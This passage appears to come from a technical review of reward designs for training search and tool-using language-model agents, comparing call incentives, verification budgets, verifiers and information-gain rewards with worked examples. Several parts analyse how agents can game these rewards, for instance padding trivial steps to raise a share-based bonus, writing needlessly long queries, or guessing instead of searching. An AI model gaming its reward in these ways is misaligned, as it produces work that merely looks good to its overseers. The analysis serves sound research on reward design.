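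Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, paid for tool calls at the start of training and then phased the payment out. Their reward is +1 for success or −1 for failure, plus 0.1 for correct format and a payment for calls:

call payment = w × min(1, 0.1 × calls)

The weight w starts at 1, falls along a smooth curve to 0.5 at training step 100, and reaches zero at step 200. At the start of training, each of the first ten calls adds 0.1 to the score, whether or not the attempt succeeds. A failed attempt with ten calls scores 0.1, well below the 1.1 for a successful attempt with no calls.

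Rewarding tool use early addressed a problem that arose in training a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. When tool use earned no reward, the model's first programs often failed with errors, and it soon stopped writing code and reasoned in text alone. With a constant reward, it learned to use the tool but then made so many calls that it ran out of room before giving an answer, and its accuracy fell. The fading reward avoided both outcomes. This demonstration is clearer than most in this area because the three runs differ in the reward for tool use.

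The effect varied with the model and the task. All of these agents also learned by replaying their own earlier successes. Adding the fading reward to that method raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME-25 from 56.9% to 60.1%. On household tasks in a text game, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.3% to 88.9%, but lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's from 90.6% to 85.2%.

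An agent can keep making many calls after a strong early incentive to do so has ended. Qin and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter agent averaged about 14.5 calls per question across seven question-answering benchmarks. It scored 46.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions link several facts, against 37.0% for Search-R1, an earlier agent trained on answers alone. On Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough, it scored 35.7% against Search-R1's 39.3%. Qin and colleagues credit the encouragement to search for the gains on multi-fact questions, but their training also replayed successes.

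### Charging for calls

Other researchers wanted to reduce the number of calls. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports that tool calls grow steadily under standard training, even when the model already knows the answer. A needless search wastes resources and can return misleading text that overrides correct reasoning. The paper's method led to 18% fewer calls than standard training and raised accuracy by 1.85 points on average.

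Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, proposed one of the first rewards for this purpose, called OTC. They assume that for each model and question there is a smallest number of calls that leads to a correct answer. In the version for PPO, they multiply the answer reward by a factor that shrinks with each call:

factor = cos(π × calls / (2 × calls + c))

The constant c sets how fast the factor falls. With c = 4, for example:

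| Calls | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a correct answer | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

A wrong answer earns nothing however many calls it took, so the agent isn't rewarded for failing quickly. But guessing can still earn more than searching. Suppose the agent remembers the answer correctly half the time and could raise this to 90% with four searches. A correct answer earns 1.00 with no searches and 0.50 with four, so guessing earns 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.50 on average, while searching earns 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45. An answer-only reward would favour searching by 0.9 to 0.5.

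The version for GRPO allows more calls on hard questions. It compares each correct attempt with the correct attempt in the group that used the fewest calls, so if that attempt used ten, ten becomes the standard. Later rounds of training can lower this standard but not raise it, so one lucky guess from memory can set it to zero, and every successful search on that question then counts as excessive. *CARE-PO* (2026) makes the related criticism that the standard drifts as the agent changes.

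Wang, Qian and colleagues report up to 68.3% fewer tool calls and up to 215.4% higher "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls, with comparable accuracy. The second figure follows from the first, because if accuracy stays the same, cutting calls by 68.3% multiplies productivity by 1 / 0.317, an increase of about 215%. Productivity can also rise when the agent gets worse. If an agent goes from 60 correct answers with 200 calls to 50 correct answers with 60 calls, its productivity rises from 0.30 to 0.83.

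Later papers report less favorable accuracy results for OTC. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a penalty that adjusts for a question's difficulty, compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. OTC lost accuracy, with a 14.2% drop in exact matches in one case, while AdaTIR gained 6.6 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems with 44.4% fewer calls. The comparison allowed only one call per problem, so it tested whether an agent used its tool, not how many calls it chose to make. AdaTIR's developers also ran the comparison themselves.

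*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that aggressive penalties can make training unstable, and that a small fixed budget of calls cuts off attempts at problems that need many steps. According to *Act Wisely* (2026), a strong penalty makes the agent avoid necessary calls on hard tasks, while a mild one has almost no effect once the algorithm divides by a standard deviation that comes mostly from the difference between right and wrong answers. In the *LexiHorizon* example, 15 extra calls likewise barely changed the advantage in a mixed group. *Act Wisely* therefore calculates two advantages, one for accuracy over all attempts and one for efficiency over the correct attempts only, and combines them at the end. This way, a large number of failures doesn't hide the difference between short and long successes.

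### Judging whether each search was necessary

A count of tool calls treats necessary and unnecessary searches alike. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests each step of an attempt. It requires the agent to divide its work into steps, each of which answers a smaller question either by searching or from memory.

For a search step, the agent's own model answers the search query as a separate question, without any search results. GPT-4.1 mini then compares this answer with the conclusion the agent reached after searching. If they agree, the search was needless. In the film question, a model that can say who won Best Actor for *The Revenant* without searching gets no credit for looking it up. For a step from memory, GPT-5 mini checks whether the reasoning and conclusion are correct. If they are wrong, the agent should have searched, and the step counts as a missing search.

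The reward is 0.8 for a correct answer, 0.2 for correct format, and a bonus if the attempt has both:

bonus = 0.4 × sound steps / all steps

A step is sound if it passes its test. If the agent looks up DiCaprio needlessly but has to search for the director of *Titanic*, one of its two steps is sound and it earns 1.2. It would earn 1.4 if it recalled DiCaprio and searched only for the director. Padding can raise this reward too, because the bonus depends on the share of steps that are sound. Two extra steps that state obvious facts from memory would raise the 1.2 to 1.3 with no extra tool calls.

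Under this reward, a three-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.75 searches per question over seven benchmarks, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1 trained from the same model. The paper's most prominent result, a fall in needless searches from over 27% to 2.3%, exaggerates the reward's effect because the higher figure comes from agents in earlier work. In Wu and colleagues' own runs without the bonus, only 3.8% to 8.4% of searches were needless, and the rate was 5.2% for the agent that reached 2.3% with it.

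They also trained agents with only one of the two tests. The table shows results for the same three-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. Needless searches are given as a share of all search steps, and missing searches as a share of all steps from memory.

| Bonus based on | Accuracy | Needless searches | Missing searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (answer and format only) | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
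| Needless searches only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Missing searches only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the test for missing searches. Discouraging only needless searches made the agent more reluctant to search, and its accuracy fell slightly. Combining the tests gave the best accuracy, but by only 0.8 points over the missing-search test alone, a lead that might not recur if the training were repeated. The combination also achieved only about a third of the reduction in missing searches that the missing-search test achieved alone. The same two judge models supplied the labels in training and in testing, so the accuracy scores and the number of searches are more reliable evidence than the two error rates.

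Wu and colleagues also varied the weight of the bonus. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the rate of needless searches was 5.5%, 4.9% and 5.2%, and accuracy was 59.6%, 64.1% and 62.5%. The middle weight therefore gave both the fewest needless searches and the highest accuracy. They suggest that too large a bonus favours short, cautious attempts and makes the agent less likely to add steps that could correct a mistake.

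### Easy questions, hard questions and wrong answers

The table applies the designs to the same two attempts, where their differences are clearest. One attempt makes 2 calls and the other makes 20. All the calls are new and split equally between searches and page queries, and both attempts follow the required layout. The OTC row uses the PPO version with c = 4, and the *DR-MMSearchAgent* row uses μ = 4 and σ = 1.2 for correct answers.

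| Reward | Right, 2 calls | Right, 20 calls | Wrong, 2 calls | Wrong, 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| *LexiHorizon* | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| *DR-MMSearchAgent* | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.2, plus up to 0.1 near the higher target | 0.2, plus up to 0.1 near the higher target |
| Qin and colleagues, first step | 1.30 | 2.10 | −0.70 | 0.10 |
| Qin and colleagues, after step 200 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
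| OTC | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On an easy question, nearly every attempt succeeds, so the first two columns determine what the agent learns. *LexiHorizon* favours the long attempt, OTC strongly favours the short one, and Singh and colleagues' reward favours neither. Under Wu and colleagues' reward, the result depends on what the agent already knew, and the agent does best by answering from memory wherever its memory is reliable. That is probably the most sensible behaviour here, although the reward gives the agent no credit for confirming a fact it remembers correctly.

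On a hard question that the agent sometimes gets right, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer matters more. For most of these rewards, the difference is still large at 20 calls, so a long search that succeeds still gets strong reinforcement. For OTC it falls to 0.14, which could teach the agent to give up on questions that need a lot of searching. The GRPO version of OTC avoids this as long as no shorter attempt has succeeded.

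When every attempt fails, only the last two columns matter. OTC and the reward from Wu and colleagues give all well-formed failures the same score, so the agent learns nothing from them. The same is true of *LexiHorizon* when none of the failures is repetitive. Singh and colleagues' reward scores the long failure 0.29 higher, *DR-MMSearchAgent* favours failures near its higher target, and Qin and colleagues' reward favours long failures early in training. These three are based on the assumption that the agent failed because it searched too little. That is plausible when the missing fact is somewhere on the web, but an agent that misread a page it had already found would learn to make unnecessary searches.

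No experiment has compared all of these rewards on the same model. On the same seven benchmarks, Qin and colleagues' agent made about eight times as many calls per question as Wu and colleagues' agent, but the models and training methods also differed. *CARE-PO* points out that each OTC training run produces an agent with one level of tool use, so a developer who wants a different level has to train again. The other designs have the same drawback.

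## How a reward divides effort between exploring and checking

A reward that controls the number of calls doesn't determine whether the agent uses them for exploring or checking. In the Fathom reward, the verification budget, B_v, is meant to control this. Whether it succeeds depends on what counts as a check and how much reward the agent gets for one.

### What makes a call a check

Suppose the agent has read on an encyclopedia page that James Cameron directed *Titanic*. To test this, it needs a source that didn't rely on the encyclopedia, since a site that copied the page would repeat any mistake. The agent also has to ask a question whose answer could contradict the claim. "Who directed the film?" could return another name. A request for evidence that Cameron directed it is more likely to return supporting sentences or nothing, because the model that reads the page returns only what is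 relevant to the request. If the second source names somebody else, the agent has to respond, perhaps by opening a third source, instead of answering "Cameron" anyway.

The Fathom label for a verification query covers little of this. It requires a new address and an earlier query about the same thing. A copied page meets the first requirement if its address is new, and the agent gets the same credit whether or not it takes the result into account.

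A good check can take much less work than repeating the task. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier to decide whether another agent has completed a computer task, such as adding notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, prompted to do the same job, requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained verifier looked for a slide without notes and stopped when it found one, which was enough to show that the task was incomplete.

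Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, measured how much the design of a check matters. Their system, DeepVerifier, summarises an agent's attempt, picks out suspicious steps and asks up to three follow-up questions that outside evidence can settle. It then accepts or rejects the answer. They also tested a version that could not look anything up and a version that could, but had no targeted questions. Their percentages imply a test on 90 answers, 42 of them wrong:

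| Verifier | Wrong answers rejected (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 |
| Without outside evidence | 6 | 0 |
| Without targeted questions | 20 | 3 |

Without outside evidence, the verifier caught only obvious failures. Without targeted questions, it tended to solve the whole task again and could make the same mistakes as the original agent. DeepVerifier caught the most errors but also raised the most false alarms.

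### What the verification budget controls

Consider an attempt at the film question with two new searches, one page query that finds the director, and four checks of the name at other addresses. The budget determines how many of the four checks count as redundant:

| B_v | Redundant checks | Reward if the answer is right | Reward if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
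| 2 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.21 |

Raising the budget helps this attempt. But if the agent had spent the four calls on new pages about other subjects, it would have earned 1.10 or 0.21 at every budget. With no extra calls, it would have earned 1.10 or 0.16. So even at the highest budget in the table, checks are only as valuable as exploration.

Raising the budget B_v also has no effect on an agent that seldom checks. If no attempt checks any claim more than once, increasing B_v from 1 to 3 leaves every reward unchanged. Lowering it to 0 would change rewards, because the first check of a claim would then count as redundant. B_v can therefore limit checking, but it can't create an incentive to check more than the agent already does.

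The reward also doesn't set the share of calls that go to checking. An agent can reach the page-query cap with 16 exploration queries and no checks, or with eight exploration queries and eight checks, and earn the same 0.2. Because the budget applies to each claim separately, the agent can also earn credit by checking many claims once, including claims that were never in doubt. Singh and colleagues' plot of unique calls during training combines exploration and verification, so it doesn't show how the agent divided its effort.

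### Separate caps for the two kinds of call

A designer who wanted to influence the share directly could give exploration and verification separate caps. As an illustration, the credit for calls in a wrong attempt might become:

0.2 × min(1, D_S / 8) + 0.1 × min(1, D_E / 12) + 0.1 × min(1, V / 4)

Here D_E is the number of exploration queries minus redundant page queries, and V is the number of verification queries within the budget. The maximum is still 0.4, so a wrong attempt can't outscore a correct one. Sixteen exploration queries would now earn 0.1 instead of 0.2, while 12 exploration queries and four verification queries would earn the full 0.2. Each of the first four verification queries would be worth 0.025, three times as much as an exploration query.

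This would give the agent a reason to check, but any four checks would earn the credit. The safest choice would be to check facts that are easy to confirm, such as the year *Titanic* came out. The credit would also go only to attempts with wrong answers, in which the checks tested a claim other than the mistaken one, missed the error, or exposed it without leading the agent to a correct answer.

Giving correct attempts credit for checks would remove that oddity. But like the *LexiHorizon* bonus, this credit would encourage extra calls most strongly on questions the agent already answers correctly every time.

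### What a check is worth

The value of a check depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and what the agent does with the result. Suppose an answer is right with probability 0.7. If it is wrong, a check catches the error with probability 0.8, and the agent then repairs it half the time. If it is right, the check raises a false alarm with probability 0.1, and the agent then spoils the answer half the time. The change in the chance of a correct answer is:

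0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.12 − 0.035 = 0.085

The check raises the chance of success from 70% to 78.5%, and the answer reward already accounts for this improvement. If a correct attempt earns about 0.9 more than a wrong one, the check adds about 0.077 to the average reward. The flat credit of 0.0125 for a new page query applies only when the attempt still fails, so it adds 0.215 × 0.0125 ≈ 0.0027.

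The flat credit is small, but it also favours the wrong checks:

| Kind of check | Errors caught | False alarms | Change in chance of success | Average flat credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 80% | 10% | +0.085 | 0.0027 |
| Always confirms the answer | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.0038 |
| Misleading | 20% | 30% | −0.075 | 0.0047 |

A worse check leaves more attempts with wrong answers, and the credit goes to those attempts. The answer reward ranks the three checks correctly.

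A check also loses value as the answer becomes more likely to be right. With the error rates of the useful check, the gain is 0.4 − 0.45p, where p is the chance that the answer was already right. The gain falls to zero when p is about 89%. Above that, false alarms do more harm than corrections do good, which a fixed budget per claim doesn't account for.

The figures for DeepVerifier allow a rough test of the calculation. Out of 90 answers, DeepVerifier rejected 30 wrong ones and 10 right ones. If an agent repaired half of those wrong answers and spoiled half of the right ones, it would gain 10 correct answers, or about 11 points. When Wan and colleagues gave an agent DeepVerifier's feedback, its accuracy on web questions rose by about 11 points over ten rounds. The close match is partly luck, since ten rounds give the agent many more chances to repair and spoil answers.

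One remaining argument for extra credit is that an improvement of 8.5 percentage points is hard to detect in groups of five attempts. It would take roughly 200 attempts with the check and 200 without it to distinguish the difference from chance. The effect can accumulate over the tens of thousands of attempts in training, but only if the agent sometimes makes useful checks, because the answer reward can't reinforce checks that never happen.

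### Rewarding a check only when there is doubt

Wang, Lu and colleagues addressed this problem with a reward that depends on both the verdict and whether the verifier investigated. Their verifier first sees a record of the other agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It can give a verdict immediately or send a second model, called the probe, to inspect the computer.

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
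|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| None, or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

An immediate verdict that is right with probability q earns an average reward of 1.7q − 0.7, and a verdict after probing that is right with probability c earns c − 0.3. Suppose a verdict after probing is right 90% of the time, for an average of 0.6. A verifier whose immediate verdict would be right 70% of the time should probe, because answering immediately would earn only 0.49. One that would already be right 90% of the time should answer immediately, because that would earn 0.83.

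Even this schedule rewards some uninformative checks. A probe that reveals nothing leaves c equal to q, but it still raises the average reward when q is below 0.57, because an incorrect verdict is penalized less after a probe. For a yes-or-no verdict, this range is narrow, from about 0.5 to 0.57, because guessing is right about half the time. A flat credit rewards uninformative checks at every value of q.

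The schedule seems to work in practice. On desktop tasks, a four-billion-parameter verifier agreed with the true outcome 73.7% of the time before training, 79.4% after imitating examples and 82.0% after reinforcement learning. Wang, Lu and colleagues then used the verifier to supply rewards for training another agent. In this role, the trained verifier probed less often than the untrained version (4.3% of the time against 5.7%) and agreed with the true outcome more often (81.4% against 77.8%). The researchers report no run with a reward for correctness alone, so some of the improvement might have occurred without the schedule.

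### Training search agents to verify

Researchers have mostly used examples or grades on the final response to teach search agents to verify their work, without rewarding individual checks. At Alibaba, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used examples to train the eight-billion-parameter agent in *Marco DeepResearch*. To make the examples, they had one agent divide a question into parts, another search for the answers, and a third use web tools to verify each partial result and the final answer. When a check failed, the responsible agent revised its work. The researchers then rewrote these joint attempts as the work of a single agent and trained their model to imitate them. They also used a verifier to diagnose failed attempts, and kept the retries that reached the right answer.

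Adding the verified group attempts to the training examples raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 points over four benchmarks. The gain was 5.2 points on GAIA, which has multi-step tasks for general assistants, but only 0.7 on a sample from BrowseComp, whose answers are deliberately hard to find on the web. The new examples also showed how to divide a task into parts, so verification may not explain the whole gain. Later reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, raised accuracy by a further 0.8 to 6.7 points. Zhu and colleagues count tool calls in the training examples but not in the trained agents' attempts, so we can't tell whether the agents learned to check more often.

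In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) made verification part of the reward by using a rubric, a list of requirements that a judge model checks the final response against. They split each question into single facts. In the film question, these might be that the actor won Best Actor for *The Revenant*, that the same actor starred in a certain 1997 film, and that the person named in the answer directed it. The response gets credit for a fact if it names the people and things involved, cites pages that support the fact, and connects the fact to the answer through other supported facts.

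The reward is:

reward = correct × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of facts supported / best share in the group)

If the best attempt in the group supports all three facts, a correct answer earns 1.0 if it supports all three and 0.8 if it supports only one. A wrong answer earns nothing. This reward encourages the agent to establish every condition in the question, but the agent can earn full credit with one page per fact, even if nothing it did could have exposed a mistake on those pages.

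The results for the four-billion-parameter agent, with room for 128,000 tokens of working text, were:

| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | XBench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 14.7% | 17.5% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Facts count in correct attempts | 17.5% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 50.2% |
| The same, but facts need not connect to the answer | 15.1% | 20.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% |
| Facts count in all attempts | 13.3% | 14.0% | 40.3% | 40.8% |

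The reward for supported facts raised accuracy by an average of 8.0 points over the answer-only reward. It also changed how much the agents searched. The number of calls fell at first under both rewards, then rose under the reward for supported facts. Under the answer-only reward it kept falling, and the agents began to guess from the last few clues in a question without checking the others. On questions that all the compared agents could solve, the 30-billion-parameter agent trained with the reward for supported facts cited 4.3 pages per answer instead of 3.5 and supported 6.6 of about ten facts instead of 5.3.

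The last row of the table is evidence against rewarding good steps in failed attempts. When wrong attempts also earned credit for supported facts, accuracy fell below the answer-only level on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to groups with few correct attempts, in which some wrong attempts received positive advantages. Singh and colleagues' reward also gives credit to wrong attempts, and it did better than their answer-only reward. But they changed how right and wrong attempts were rewarded at the same time, so Zhang and colleagues' comparison tests the effect of crediting wrong attempts more directly.

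*Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise rewards verification only when the final answer is correct, to prevent reward hacking. The agent verifies by marking each search result as useful or not, and it learns to match another model's marks, which is closer to filtering than to testing a claim. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, citation quality makes up 0.2 of the reward and sufficient use of search tools another 0.1. Neither part specifically rewards searching for contradicting evidence.

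### Leaving the checks to a separate verifier

A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and add a verifier when the agent is in use. This is easier to adjust than a trained habit, because the developer can run more checks on hard questions and none on easy ones without retraining the agent. *FineVerify* (2026) describes one such method, which breaks the question into smaller ones, checks each candidate answer against them and selects the best. It needs neither training nor access to the full record of the search.

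Verifying answers at test time produced larger measured gains than training on verification examples. Zhu and colleagues let their trained agent restart with a clean context when it got stuck, then had the same model verify each proposed answer and compare the candidates at the end. Verification added 8.2 to 10.0 points over restarts alone. However, it used extra computation on every question, with a limit of 600 tool calls, whereas training on examples is done only once.

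Verification can sometimes reduce the total work. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), by the MiroMind Team, presents a search agent, MiroThinker-1.7, trained with a reward based only on correctness and format. A second system, H1, adds two verifiers. The local verifier prompts the agent to consider alternatives and seek feedback during the search, so that it doesn't keep confirming its first idea. The global verifier reviews the collected evidence, requests more if there isn't enough, and selects the best-supported answer.

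On 295 hard BrowseComp questions, the local verifier raised accuracy from 32.1% to 58.5% and cut the average number of steps from 1,185 to 211. MiroThinker-1.7 can restart after 300 steps without a valid answer, so 1,185 steps is about four full-length attempts. Timely feedback may have prevented many of these restarts. The team chose the questions because MiroThinker-1.7 often failed on them, which may exaggerate the gain in accuracy. On the whole benchmark, H1 scored 88.2% and MiroThinker-1.7 scored 74.0%, but H1 used far more computation. With a quarter of that computation, H1 scored 85.9%.

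More rounds of checking don't always help. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, an agent's accuracy on GAIA rose from about 52% to a peak of 60% after four rounds of feedback, then fell to 59% by the tenth. The verifier found fewer new errors as the rounds went on, but it kept rejecting some correct answers. On XBench, accuracy rose from 41% to 47% in two rounds but ended at 44%.

A verifier that checks only finished answers also cannot prevent an agent from wasting calls on the wrong film. When Wan and colleagues classified 555 errors in failed attempts, the largest group involved finding sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence, and early mistakes often led to long, unproductive searches. This favours agents that check important facts as they go. But it is difficult to teach agents to choose checks that give strong evidence. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026),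 which studies agents that work through a computer's command line, describes this as an open question.

An agent can also benefit from both training and a separate verifier. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on ordinary agent examples and 4,646 examples of verification. Feedback from the verifier, DeepVerifier, then raised the model's accuracy on GAIA by 5.5 points, compared with 2.6 points for a model trained on the ordinary examples alone.

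## Measuring the information a tool call adds

A search can be worded differently from earlier ones and still find nothing new. In *SPADER*, Shi, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to list every correct answer to a question, and they asked one of these agents which municipalities are in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania. It made 34 searches, changing the wording from, for example, "Luzerne County municipal list 2023" to "PA Luzerne County incorporated areas". The results were mostly the same general text about the county, and the last 12 rounds of searching turned up no new municipality. The agent named five places, of which two were among the 75 correct answers. A small change in wording can also find something new, as when adding "1997" to an earlier search for DiCaprio's films may bring up *Titanic*.

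A reward can score what a tool call returned instead of how the call looks. To define what counts as useful, the designer has to know something in advance, such as the correct answer or the documents that contain it.

### Similarity to the required documents

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, compare search results with the documents that hold the answer. The comparison uses a standard similarity score, from 0 to 1, that depends on shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. For each required document, the training program remembers the best similarity so far, and a search earns credit only for improving on it:

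gain = average over required documents of max(0, new similarity − best so far)

penalty = results that an earlier search also returned / all results of this search

step reward = gain − penalty

Suppose the film question requires two documents, the encyclopedia pages on *The Revenant* and *Titanic*, and each search returns three results. The first search finds the *Revenant* page, which has a similarity of 1 to itself and, say, 0.1 to the *Titanic* page. The gain is (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55. The reward for the second search depends on what it returns:

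| Results of the second search | Gain | Penalty | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Revenant* page again, two irrelevant new pages | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| The *Titanic* page, two irrelevant new pages | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| The *Titanic* page, the *Revenant* page again, one irrelevant new page | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The third row shows a weakness in the reward. The search found everything that was still missing, but it lost most of its reward because it also returned a page the agent already had. On a question with four required documents, finding one adds at most 0.25, so a single repeated result would make the reward negative.

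Similarity to the required page is also a rough measure of whether a result supports the answer. A page about the music in *Titanic* shares many words with the required page but doesn't name the director, while an interview in which Cameron discusses directing the film may share few.

The method needs more preparation than most. In addition to the required documents, it uses reference search terms for each part of a question. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write these terms and added a reward for matching them. With a three-billion-parameter model, exact matches averaged 29.4% over four benchmarks, compared with about 18% when the same algorithm rewarded only the answer. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the averages were 36.2% and 32.2%.

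In their ablations, the gain helped more in the smaller model and the penalty helped more in the larger one. The smaller model scored 29.8% with the gain alone and 19.0% with the penalty alone. The larger model's average fell to 34.0% without the gain and to 31.5% without the penalty. The penalty may matter more for a model that already searches fairly well, but the difference could also come from variation between training runs.

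### The model's probability of the correct answer

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, need only the correct answer. Their method, IGPO, measures how much each turn (one round of reasoning, tool call and result) raises the model's own probability of that answer. After each turn, the training program puts the correct answer where the agent's answer would go and calculates how probable the model finds it:

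gain = log p(correct answer, after this turn) − log p(correct answer, before this turn)

The program averages the logarithm over the answer's tokens so it doesn't penalize long answers. If the *Titanic* page raises the typical probability of a token in "James Cameron" from 5% to 40%, the gain is log(0.40 / 0.05) = 2.08. If another page then raises it from 40% to 44%, the gain is only 0.10.

This adds less than 0.02% to the time for a training step, because the program only scores a few extra tokens and the model doesn't have to write anything. With a seven-billion-parameter model, IGPO averaged 60.2 over seven benchmarks on a score for word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 51.9 for GRPO with an answer-only reward. With a three-billion-parameter model, the averages were 48.9 and 32.3. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) later used the same kind of gain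 to decide which unfinished attempts to continue.

A turn contains reasoning as well as a search, so the probability can rise because of the reasoning rather than the search. In *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to isolate what the search results contribute. For each search, the training program makes three copies of the attempt. In each copy, it keeps everything before the search results and replaces the documents, and the agent's summary of them, with those from searches on unrelated questions.

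gain = log p(correct answer, with the real results) − average log p(correct answer, with unrelated results)

Removing the results instead would also shorten the text, which can affect the probability regardless of the search's quality. In a comparison of the two designs, replacing the results with unrelated ones gave 43.0% exact matches, and removing them gave 40.3%.

Liang and colleagues work through a question that asks who fathered "the father of modern experimental psychology". The psychologist is Wilhelm Wundt, and the answer is his father, Maximilian Wundt.

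| Search | Log probability, real results | Log probability, unrelated results | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father of modern experimental psychology | −2.07 | −3.59 | 1.52 |
| Wilhelm Wundt's father | −0.41 | −1.15 | 0.74 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the second turn with −0.41 − (−2.07) = 1.66, more than twice as much. The extra 0.92 appears even when the documents are irrelevant, probably because the agent has worked out by then that it needs Wilhelm Wundt's father.

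The raw gains are noisy, so the program sets any gain between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. It also multiplies negative gains by 0.1. When they were left at full strength, the agent learned to avoid searching. It drifted towards one search per attempt, compared with about 1.85 under the normal setting, and exact matches fell to 39.1%. The program also divides the credit by query length, because the agent otherwise learned to write needlessly long queries.

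The three-billion-parameter agent averaged 43.0% exact matches over three training runs with the gain and 40.5% over three without it. The standard deviations were 0.5 and 0.8 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Training steps took 6.4% longer with the gain.

### Why the measure needs a capable reader

These gains depend on whether the model can recognise useful evidence. A page that names DiCaprio as the Best Actor winner but doesn't mention James Cameron makes "James Cameron" more probable only if the model can roughly fill in the remaining steps from information it already has. With a weaker model, this necessary search may get no credit. It also gets none with a model that has memorised the answer, because the probability was high from the start.

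A gain near zero can therefore mean either that the model could already answer the question or that the passage added little. *Dr. Free* (2026), which uses a similar measure to choose training questions, notes the same problem. Good evidence can even lower the probability of the correct answer. When Liang and colleagues' agent looked up when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the results mentioned both 1887 and 1889. The model then gave a slightly lower probability to 1889, the correct year, so a sensible search had a gain of −0.24. The filter for small gains exists partly for such cases.

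One remedy is to compute the probability with a model that is better at interpreting the evidence. *TIPS* (Xie et al., 2026) uses a separate teacher model for this. With a seven-billion-parameter agent, this raised exact matches by 11.8% relative to PPO. However, the teacher must run on every turn, and its probability may rise in response to evidence that the agent cannot yet use.

When the reader is good enough, the measure can distinguish failed attempts from one another. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) gives two examples. A search for a magazine returned text about a song and scored −0.915. Another search found the actor who played a hitman and scored 0.808, although the agent then gave a wrong answer.

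Any mistake in the reference answer also distorts the measure. Liang and colleagues use the example of who directed the film that won Best Picture in 1994, and treat Robert Zemeckis, the director of *Forrest Gump*, as the correct answer. In one attempt, the agent searched vaguely and answered Steven Spielberg, which is arguably right because *Schindler's List* won at the ceremony held in 1994. Evidence for Spielberg would still tend to lower the reward.

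### Questions with many correct answers

For questions such as the one about Luzerne County, Shi and colleagues count the correct answers that appear in the search results. An answer earns credit only the first time it appears in an attempt, and it earns more if few other attempts at the question found it:

credit for a new correct answer = 1 + 4 / N

search reward = (total credit − 0.01) / number of correct answers

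N is the number of attempts, out of 16, that found the answer. An answer that all 16 found earns 1.25, while one that a single attempt found earns 5. If a question has 20 correct answers, and a search finds two that every attempt finds and one that no other attempt finds, the search's reward is (1.25 + 1.25 + 5 − 0.01) / 20 ≈ 0.37. On the same question, a search that finds nothing new loses only 0.0005, so the 0.01 penalty hardly discourages useless searches. The main incentive to stop comes from the separate reward for an accurate final list.

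The extra credit for rare finds is meant to stop agents from listing only the prominent answers, a common failure. An eight-billion-parameter agent trained with this credit averaged 36.7 over four benchmarks on a score that combines the accuracy and completeness of the list, compared with 28.1 for GRPO with an answer-only reward and 33.5 for a version of StepSearch. Some extra credit is necessary for this result, but the exact amount matters little. Changing the 4 in the formula to 0, 1 or 8 gave scores of 23.8, 35.4 and about 36, respectively.

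The flat credit of 1 also matters. The agent that made 34 searches for municipalities was trained without it, and that version averaged 27.1. The agent trained with the full reward made nine searches on the same question and listed 42 places, about 14 of them correct.

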